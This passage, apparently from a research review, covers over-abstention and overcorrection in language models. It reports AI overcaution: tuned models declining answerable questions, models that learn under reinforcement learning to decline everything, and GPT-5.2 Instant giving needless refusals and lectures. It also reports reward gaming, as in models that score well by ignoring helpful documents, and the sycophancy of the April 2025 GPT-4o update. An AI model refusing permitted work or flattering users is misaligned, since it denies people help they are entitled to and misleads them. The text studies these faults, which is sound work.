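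They compared the untuned model with two tuned versions. One learned to decline through standard relabelling, apparently without documents in its training prompts. The other trained on prompts full of irrelevant documents, where the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. The table gives, for each version, the share of questions it declined despite knowing the answer.

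| Documents in the prompt | Untuned | Relabelling, no documents | Relabelling, irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents made even the untuned model decline more than a third of the questions it could answer, and standard relabelling nearly doubled that share. The percentages are consistent with a set of 152 known questions, of which the untuned model would have declined 54 and the relabelled model 103. The relabelled model had not been trained on this kind of prompt, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the increase.

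Training with irrelevant documents reduced over-abstention when the model was given such documents, but caused it when one of the ten documents contained the answer. In that case, the model declined 23% of all questions and 17.1% of those it could have answered without any document. Its overall accuracy, which counts right answers and proper refusals, was 78.7%, compared with 86.3% for the untuned model. Zhou and colleagues think refusal-tuned models ignore useful documents when they can't answer without them. The documents had never helped in training, so a model could do well by ignoring them.

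Zhou and colleagues also tried a mixture that included training prompts with relevant documents. When all ten documents were irrelevant, the resulting model declined only 2% of known questions, but it also declined only 8.6% of those it should have declined. Adding a separate check worked better. It compared the model's uncertainty with and without the documents and used the difference to determine whether the model should answer from memory, answer from the documents or decline. With ten irrelevant documents, the check cut the second tuned model's over-abstention from 27.0% to 17.6% and raised its overall accuracy from 62.0% to 72.9%.

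### Familiar names and known facts

Refusal-aware tuning works only if something inside the model indicates whether it knows an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a possible indicator in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They approximated the model's computation with features, units that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthen or suppress others.

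The researchers describe a circuit in which "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and things suppress them, which lets the model reply. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball because his name activates the familiar-entity features. The name of Michael Batkin, an invented person, doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

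This circuit responds to whether the model recognises the subject, which it can do without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model couldn't recall his papers.

Over-abstention would be the opposite error. A model might have learned a minor novelist's birthplace from an article about the town, but decline to answer because the novelist's name is barely familiar. Refusal-aware tuning could encourage this. Models get more questions wrong about obscure people, so most training examples with obscure names would have "I don't know" as the target answer, and a model could do well in training by using the name alone to decide whether to answer.

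Lindsey and colleagues didn't test that prediction or compare the model before and after training to decline. They studied a small number of prompts in one model, and report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Batkin experiment is good evidence that recognising a name can switch off a refusal, but it doesn't show how often the model declines a question it could answer because the subject seems unfamiliar.

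### New subjects, familiar kinds of question

A model that has learned to consult its own knowledge should also decline appropriately on subjects missing from its training. Zhang and colleagues argued that this happens and called refusal a "meta-skill". When they trained on half the subjects in a dataset and tested on the other half, R-Tuning had better average precision than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary finding by Shangbin Feng and colleagues (2024) that abstention training carried over poorly to new domains and models.

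Yang and colleagues' tests help explain how both could be right. They asked their models about scientific papers from 2023, which Llama-2 could not have known, and also asked 1,000 general questions that it very probably could answer. The version that expressed confidence in words declined 80% of the first set and only 3.6% of the second, but a model could get the same result just by noticing that a question is about a recent paper. On Non-AmbigQA, where known and unknown questions look alike, the same version could still tell them apart, but much less well, declining 51% of the unknown questions and 14% of the known ones.

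When Zhu and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, the results depended on the baseline. Compared with the untuned model, standard relabelling removed 57% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones, no better than declining at random. Compared with ordinary tuning, it removed 18% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. So the model learned something from the "I don't know" labels that carried over to the new questions, but the harm from fine-tuning itself cancelled the benefit.

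*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, on models that answer questions about images. It used 900 questions that the accompanying image cannot settle because they are vague, rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement or depend on missing context. After supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from the same benchmark, three models declined 88–95% of these questions, up from 14–35%. None of the test images had appeared in training. However, up to 31% of the fine-tuned models' replies combined a refusal with an attempt to answer.

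They found no sign of overshoot. The tuned models never refused to describe an image, in 176 attempts each, and their accuracy on a general test of image questions hardly changed. The description request is an easy control because it looks nothing like the questions the models had learned to decline. The general test is more convincing because it has specific questions with right answers, so a model that refused many of them would have lost accuracy.

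The unanswerable test questions, though, were of the same four kinds as the benchmark's other unanswerable questions, so the experiment tested the models on new images but not on new kinds of question. The models could have learned to recognise a vague or subjective question from its wording, without checking the image. Pairing each question with two images, only one of which contains the answer, would test for this, because the wording would be the same in both cases.

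## Rewarding abstention: how the scoring rule sets the amount of overshoot

Refusal-aware tuning sets in advance which questions a model should decline. Reinforcement learning can leave that choice to the model and give one reward for a right answer, another for a wrong answer and a third for "I don't know". These three rewards determine how sure the model should be before it answers, and therefore how many questions it should decline that it would have answered correctly.

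### The threshold rule

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by the positive quantity 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering beats declining exactly when p > t. Ordinary scoring doesn't penalize errors, so t = 0 and any guess that could be right is worth making.

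At t = 0.5, an error loses 1 point, and a model with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average if it answers. At t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, and the average score is 10p − 9. A model with an 80% chance of being right therefore gains an average of 0.6 points by answering at t = 0.5 and loses an average of 1 point at t = 0.9.

If the model had an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it should decline them all at t = 0.9, even though it would have gotten about 80 right. Those 80 refusals are over-abstention by the usual definition, but the model has followed the scoring rule. Whether they are a mistake depends on how harmful errors are. At t = 0.9, avoiding one wrong answer is worth giving up as many as nine right ones, while at t = 0.5 it is worth giving up only one.

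The rule also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 95% of a group of questions correctly but is only 85% confident. At t = 0.9 it declines them all. On 100 questions, it avoids 5 errors, which saves 45 points, but gives up 95 points for right answers, so it scores 50 points lower than if it had answered. At t = 0.5 the same underconfidence does no harm, because 85% is still above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but note that later training can make a model less calibrated.

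They recommend stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that the same model can abstain more or less often as required. The reinforcement-learning experiments below instead build a single threshold into the model.

### Three values for "I don't know"

Several of these experiments give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value a for "I don't know". If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when p is above (1 + a)/2. That threshold is 25% when a is −0.5, 50% when a is 0 and 75% when a is 0.5.

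In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set *a* to 0 and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. The models declined to answer the rest. "Accuracy-only" training gave −1 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.

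| Model | Untrained | Refusal-aware tuning | Accuracy-only | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

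Compared with the untrained models, TruthRL removed three fifths to four fifths of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by at most 4.1 points. Llama's accuracy with documents rose by 6.7 points. Without documents, refusal-aware tuning removed about as many of Qwen's wrong answers as TruthRL did, but it also removed three times as many right ones.

The loss of right answers looks larger when TruthRL is compared with accuracy-only training, which shows what the same models can achieve when they always guess. TruthRL gave 5.7 to 10.3 points fewer right answers. Some of that gap would appear with any threshold above zero, because a model that always guesses is sometimes right by luck.

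Wei and colleagues also varied a for Llama on CRAG. The right answers in the table follow from the other two columns.

| Value of "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the value of an abstention (a) was raised from −0.5 to 0, the model lost about one right answer for every seven errors it avoided. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and errors by only 3.6. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, but they judge it by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the rule with a = 0. If "I don't know" were worth half a point, the model trained with a = 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with a = 0 would score 49.2. The additional abstentions are overshoot only for a developer who values a right answer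 as much as an avoided error.

### When the model declines almost everything

In a similar experiment with smaller models, one model stopped answering altogether. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

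| Value of "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the rise in the share of questions Granite declined, from 7% to 78%, is far too large to be chance. At a value of 0.3, Granite declined every question. Qwen's right answers fell by 17.4 points and its errors by 17 points, which is a reasonable tradeoff at a threshold of 65% but no gain at 50%.

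Why did one model collapse and the other not? Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse simplified models and prove that collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question scores worse on average than declining every question.
- The model decides whether to answer through machinery shared between questions, so that learning to decline hard ones also makes it decline easy ones.
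- Declining is something the model does during training, and not a cut-off that the developer applies afterwards.

With rewards of 1 and −1, the first condition holds when the model's accuracy is below the threshold. When it had to choose one of the four options, Granite was right 46.8% of the time, above the thresholds of 25% and 37.5% but below those of 50% and 65%. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, above all four. The condition therefore separates the cases in which the models mostly kept answering from those in which they mostly declined. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collapse. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama was right on 32.1% of questions, below its 50% threshold, and still answered about half of them.

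Che and colleagues also explain why a collapsed model tends to stay collapsed. If a model answers with probability σ, training changes that probability in proportion to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, which should push the model back towards answering, but the effect of this penalty shrinks by the same factor. Training still appears to be going well, because the average reward rises as the model stops answering. A model that is right 40% of the time scores −0.2 per question if it answers everything and 0 if it answers nothing.

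Within the first ten training steps of the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered. The proofs are a less reliable guide to chatbots because they make simplifying assumptions that don't hold for ordinary language models, such as that the content of answers and refusals is stored in separate parameters.

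Training can also produce too little abstention. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended maths problems with abstention valued at −0.25, it never declined to answer. Before training, the model had said "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems, so the training samples presumably contained almost no refusals to reward. Teaching the model to abstain by supervised fine-tuning first fixed this, but one version then declined 96% of problems when abstention was valued at 0.

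### Preventing the collapse

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's rewards. Its share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it declined to answer 83% of questions. Wei and colleagues had trained the same model with the same rewards on CRAG. When they tested it on Natural Questions, its share of correct answers fell only from 27.7% to 23.5%. Other settings may also have differed between the two studies. The rewards alone evidently don't determine how much a model overshoots.

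Gao and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's comparison within groups. For each sampled answer, GRPO calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that six of eight sampled answers are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so "I don't know" has an advantage of about 1.7. Early in training, groups like this, with no right answer, greatly outnumber those that teach the model to answer. Even one right answer among five wrong ones leaves "I don't know" above average. Once all eight replies are refusals, every advantage is zero and learning stops.

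KARL's reward for "I don't know" depends on the group of answers sampled for the same question. A refusal gets −1, the same as an error, if at least one answer in the group is right, and 1 if none is. At first, in part of the training data, right answers get 1 and everything else gets 0, so the model learns nothing from groups in that part that have no right answer. Later, the group-dependent reward applies to all the data.

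On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly after KARL, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% after training with TruthRL's rewards. The KARL model answered 13 percentage points more of the questions, and 60% of the additional answers were right. TruthRL's rewards favour answering when the chance of being right is above 50%, so they seem to have made Llama too cautious by their own standard. Part of the difference may come from KARL's early training, which also improves the answers.

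KARL treats a model as knowing an answer if at least one of its sampled responses is right. With eight samples, a question that the model gets right one time in ten passes this test 57% of the time, and the model is then penalized for declining to answer it. KARL therefore reduces over-abstention partly by lowering the certainty required to answer.

Che and colleagues suggest not letting the model abstain during training. The model answers every question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for being right, plus 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This second term is highest on average when c equals the model's real chance of being right. At a 70% chance, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, stating 1 earns 0.70 and stating 0 earns 0.30. After training, the developer sets the confidence below which the model abstains, and can change it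 without retraining. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration while also increasing the number of questions answered.

A separate confidence report also avoids a distortion in GRPO. Suppose a developer wants a 90% threshold and sets the penalty for errors at 9. If seven of eight replies are refusals and the eighth is wrong, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65. A penalty of 1 would give the same advantage, and a right answer in its place would get +2.65. Right and wrong answers therefore carry equal weight when a model rarely answers, which moves the threshold to 50% whatever penalty the developer chose.

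### Penalising needless refusals

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. The unanswerable ones lack a necessary fact or rest on a false premise. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked examples and then applied these rewards, varying the penalty for declining an answerable question.

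| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Without the penalty, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. With a penalty of 1, it declined hardly more of them than the untrained model did and was 8.4 points more accurate, while still declining about seven times as many unanswerable questions. But it was 10.3 points less accurate than a model trained only on answerable questions. TruthRL reports similar but larger losses.

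Penalizing the model for declining answerable questions makes declining worthwhile less often. Let s be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering scores 0.5(1 − s) on average, while declining with a correct explanation scores s, minus the penalty times (1 − s). Declining therefore scores higher on average when s exceeds one third without a penalty, or 60% with a penalty of 1. If the model has no chance of solving the question and there is no penalty, declining scores higher whenever s is above zero.

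These rewards address a narrower problem than TruthRL does. On an answerable question, admitting ignorance always earns less than a wrong guess, so the model learns to decline only when the question itself is flawed. The rewards would still encourage it to make up facts it doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Abstention rates of released models

Companies rarely publish the rewards they train with, so outsiders can measure only how often their models decline. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions generated from Wikidata, a large public database. Each question asks for a short description, including three specific facts, of a randomly chosen subject such as a person, business or painting. A program first checks whether the model declined and, if not, whether its description matches the subject. The table shows the results of this first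 check for five models, as shares of all questions.

| Model | Declined | Description didn't match | Description matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.9% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 49.7% | 3.9% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 6.6% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 7.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 21.5% | 78.1% |

Robertson and colleagues cite the first three models as examples of over-abstention. But many of the subjects are obscure, and nobody asked the models to guess on the questions they declined, so the refusals may have been appropriate.

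The other columns give a little evidence about which models abstained too much. When gpt-oss-20B answered, about half of its descriptions were of the wrong subject, so by this measure it should probably have declined more often. Claude Sonnet 4 is more likely to have abstained too much. It gave a matching description only slightly more often than Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B (both 38.8%), and it would be surprising if it recognised so few more subjects than these small models. GPT-5-Mini's figures are similar, and GPT-4.1-mini described far more subjects correctly.

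Recognising a subject is still easier than recalling three facts about it. The benchmark gives one point for each correct fact and one for declining, with no penalty for errors, so a model scores higher on average by answering if it expects to get more than one of the three facts right. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 may behave as if this threshold were much higher, which would lower their scores here but could suit users who find errors harmful. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current models.

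OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison shows more clearly how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini declined 1% of questions and answered 24% correctly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% but still answered 22% correctly, and got 26% wrong. If o4-mini had declined at random until it answered as few questions as the newer model, it would have answered only about 12% of all questions correctly.

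GPT-5-thinking-mini still answered too often under the threshold rule. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, so at t = 0.5 it would have scored −4 per 100 questions, compared with 0 for declining them all. It may also have declined some questions it would have answered correctly, since a model can abstain too often on some subjects and too rarely on others. The two models differ in more than how readily they abstain, so comparing them does not measure the effect of a single change in training.

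### Training for reasoning

Much recent reinforcement learning instead discourages abstention. Developers train models to reason using problems that all have answers and reward only correct solutions, so a guess is never worse than "I don't know". In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training with this kind of reward cut Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on Natural Questions from 32.5% to zero.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions they should decline to answer, including maths and science problems. It compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Training for reasoning raised accuracy but made the models worse at abstaining, even in maths and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer had the same two effects. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*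 (2026) reports a similar gap between newer reasoning models and their ordinary versions. Those reasoning models also wrote at least as much in response to unanswerable questions as to answerable ones.

Liang and colleagues' results for larger models fit this pattern. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 declined 9.1% of unanswerable questions, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a dedicated reasoning model, declined 31.2%. But R1 also declined fewer answerable questions (0.2% compared with 4.3%), so at least part of the difference is that R1 declines less often in general.

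Reasoning does not always have this effect. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did. OpenAI suggests that they may use their reasoning to notice when they don't know something. The results may differ from AbstentionBench's because SimpleQA tests recall of facts, whereas many questions in AbstentionBench are themselves defective. Training may also have rewarded o1 for abstaining.

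The reasoning models may also detect more unanswerable questions than they decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally, but their responses often don't reflect this. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without retraining.

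## Reports of contrarian chatbots after the 2025 sycophancy fixes

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempt to make a chatbot less sycophantic is OpenAI's work on ChatGPT since April 2025. Users later complained that ChatGPT had become cold, preachy or argumentative, and OpenAI accepted some of the complaints about tone. It is much less clear whether ChatGPT also became worse at accepting valid corrections.

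### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a Reddit post in which the model called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

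That earlier version may not have been a neutral baseline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that isolated the cause. The explanation fits the mechanism that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia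 describe, in which training amplifies whatever agreement the reward favours.

The second account also explains why OpenAI released the update. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since promised to add such tests and let behavioural problems block a launch. The new tests should catch another model like the April one, but they would catch a model that argues too much only if they also included cases where the user is right.

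The emergency change to the system prompt had the same one-sided aim. Willison published lines from the prompt before and after the change. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with instructions to be warm, honest and direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", but the new lines did not include an instruction to accept valid corrections. OpenAI later said that the "vibe" instruction had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was temporary.

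### The reductions OpenAI claimed

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that it had trained the model specifically against sycophancy. Gizmodo reported that the share of sycophantic replies in OpenAI's tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. UNN's October 2026 article *Artificial intelligence is beginning to argue with humans* repeats these figures and adds that excessive agreement fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Despite the headline, the results concern GPT-5, which was by then more than a year old.

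All of these numbers come from OpenAI. The 14.5% figure comes from targeted tests, so it is not the rate in everyday conversations. The fall alone cannot show whether the model overcorrected.

Outside researchers have also compared OpenAI's models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes two such studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings are better evidence than a company's own figures, but they concern conversations in which the model should usually resist the user.

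### Complaints about coldness and lecturing

Users first complained that GPT-5 was cold. Later in August 2025, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer because users had found it too formal. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company added small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Others wanted less warmth. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" had started to appear in replies.

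If OpenAI's tests are right, the company made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic, so the fix did not have to make the model cold. Dataconomy (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that all the optional personalities it introduced with GPT-5 also met its internal standard for reducing sycophancy. They included a "Cynic" and a "Listener", which presumably sounded very different from each other.

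OpenAI kept adjusting the tone over the following months. The table lists the main changes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its announcements, including *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). "Instant" models reply quickly, without long reasoning.

| Date | Model | Change OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and less formal |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better at recognising distress and calming users |
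| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer and more conversational by default |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded in tone |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless refusals, disclaimers and lectures |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More concise, with a more natural tone |

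OpenAI came closest to admitting an overcorrection in March 2026. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reported feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded "overly cautious or preachy". It also acknowledged that the model could seem "overbearing" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or feelings. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) describes a growing number of complaints that earlier versions sounded "stiff".

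In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, and GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it would not calculate. In another, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and the model began by assuring them that they were not broken. The user was not correcting the model in either case. The archery reply shows excessive caution about harm, a different fault from both contrarianism and over-abstention. In the other reply, the model responded to distress that the user hadn't expressed.

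OpenAI did not blame these faults on its sycophancy fixes, and some of them may have another cause. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to teach ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm users down. A model that recognised distress too readily might well tell a calm person "Stop. Take a breath.", one of the phrases OpenAI said it was cutting back in GPT-5.3. That would still be overcorrection, but it would come from the distress training rather than the sycophancy fixes.

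In the March announcement, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3 Instant relied less heavily on web results and balanced them better with its own knowledge. This change is an improvement if the model stops repeating irrelevant search results, but if it starts to rely on its memory instead of a good source, it has the fault that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured in Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's example suggests an improvement. When asked about the biggest baseball signing of the latest off-season, the old model described one from the previous year, while the new one gave the recent deal. OpenAI also reported 26.8% fewer hallucinations on high-stakes questions when the model used the web, and 19.7% fewer when it didn't. Neither figure measures how often the model rejected a correct source.

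### Complaints about needless disagreement

The evidence that ChatGPT contradicts people who are right is much weaker. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT's New Pushback Habit Looks Like an Overcorrection on Sycophancy* (2026) makes this claim and attributes it to widespread user reports, but contains no data and identifies no users.

*How To Solve ChatGPT Opposition Bias?* (2026) is a thread on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. One commenter there separates the complaint into several behaviours, such as giving unrequested counter-arguments and reopening premises the user had already settled, and warns that these may have different causes. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT two days before the thread started, and had reported that this model was sometimes too persistent and went beyond what users intended. A model that turns a simple request into a debate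 might therefore be overreaching without having any particular tendency to disagree.

In August 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises. The release note doesn't link the change to complaints. Any model trained on the new guidance would also need to be tested on true premises, since the open model Tülu 3 learned to deny true premises after training on false ones.

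Journalists' informal tests have had mixed results. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes Reddit users divided over whether ChatGPT had become less sycophantic, followed by five small tests by the reporter. ChatGPT agreed only in part when the reporter said that social media had made people happier, and when the reporter said in a new conversation that it had made people lonelier, ChatGPT replied, "Broadly, yes. But I'd qualify it." Qualifying both claims is reasonable because there is no agreed answer on how social media has affected people, though someone who wanted a simple yes might call both replies contrarian.

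In TechRadar's *I tried arguing with AI about climate change*, another reporter pressed chatbots with false claims about climate change, invented expertise and a made-up study. ChatGPT at first called some of the false claims partly right, then became firmer and began replies with "No". After emotional appeals, it apologised for being "too defensive" but did not fully concede, so its tone was a poor guide to whether it had changed its answer. A model that replies coldly may likewise correct itself when the user is right.

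### Why complaints can't measure the change

People complain when something annoys them, so complaints are not a random sample of conversations. ChatGPT also has so many users that even a rare fault produces many complaints. It has more than 900 million users a week, according to a Wall Street Journal figure relayed by Digital Trends. If one in 100,000 were wrongly contradicted and complained each week, there would be about 9,000 weekly complaints. Complaints would also rise if the rate stayed the same but more people used ChatGPT, or if an article about its "pushback habit" made users notice it.

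Users can't tell what has changed in the product. In January 2026, OpenAI altered GPT-5.2 Instant's personality through the system prompt alone, without announcing any new training. A user's chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories can also affect the replies, as can the automatic choice between quick and reasoning models. On Newgas's forum page, a commenter argued that much of the anger at GPT-5 came from a botched launch that left users with lower usage limits and weaker models. The commenter agreed, however, that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and received many complaints.

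Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, had paid raters compare replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a seven-point scale and explain their choices. It summed up GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional", and the raters slightly preferred GPT-4o. This supports the reports of a change in tone. The preferences don't show whether GPT-5 rejected more valid corrections, because a rater might prefer GPT-4o even if GPT-5 was better at judging when to change its answer.

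Some of the complaints are about older models. OpenAI began moving ordinary ChatGPT conversations to GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The newer models may not share the faults users noticed in GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.6.

### Anthropic's measurement

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Willison quotes. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, which come from different conversations and a different scoring method.

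The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, maintained its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. A model that held its position against a good objection might score well on the second criterion, depending on how the classifier judged the objection. Personal advice has no answer key, but a model can still have good reason to change its view. If Claude suggests that a friend's silence shows a lack of interest, and the user then mentions that the friend has been in hospital, Claude should reconsider, but a test of firmness alone would not reward it for doing so.

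OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't include how often a model accepted a valid correction, so they can't be used to tell whether any reduction in sycophancy also made the models more likely to reject valid corrections. The complaints about ChatGPT also don't establish whether Claude, Google's Gemini or other chatbots have overcorrected.

### The comparison that would settle it

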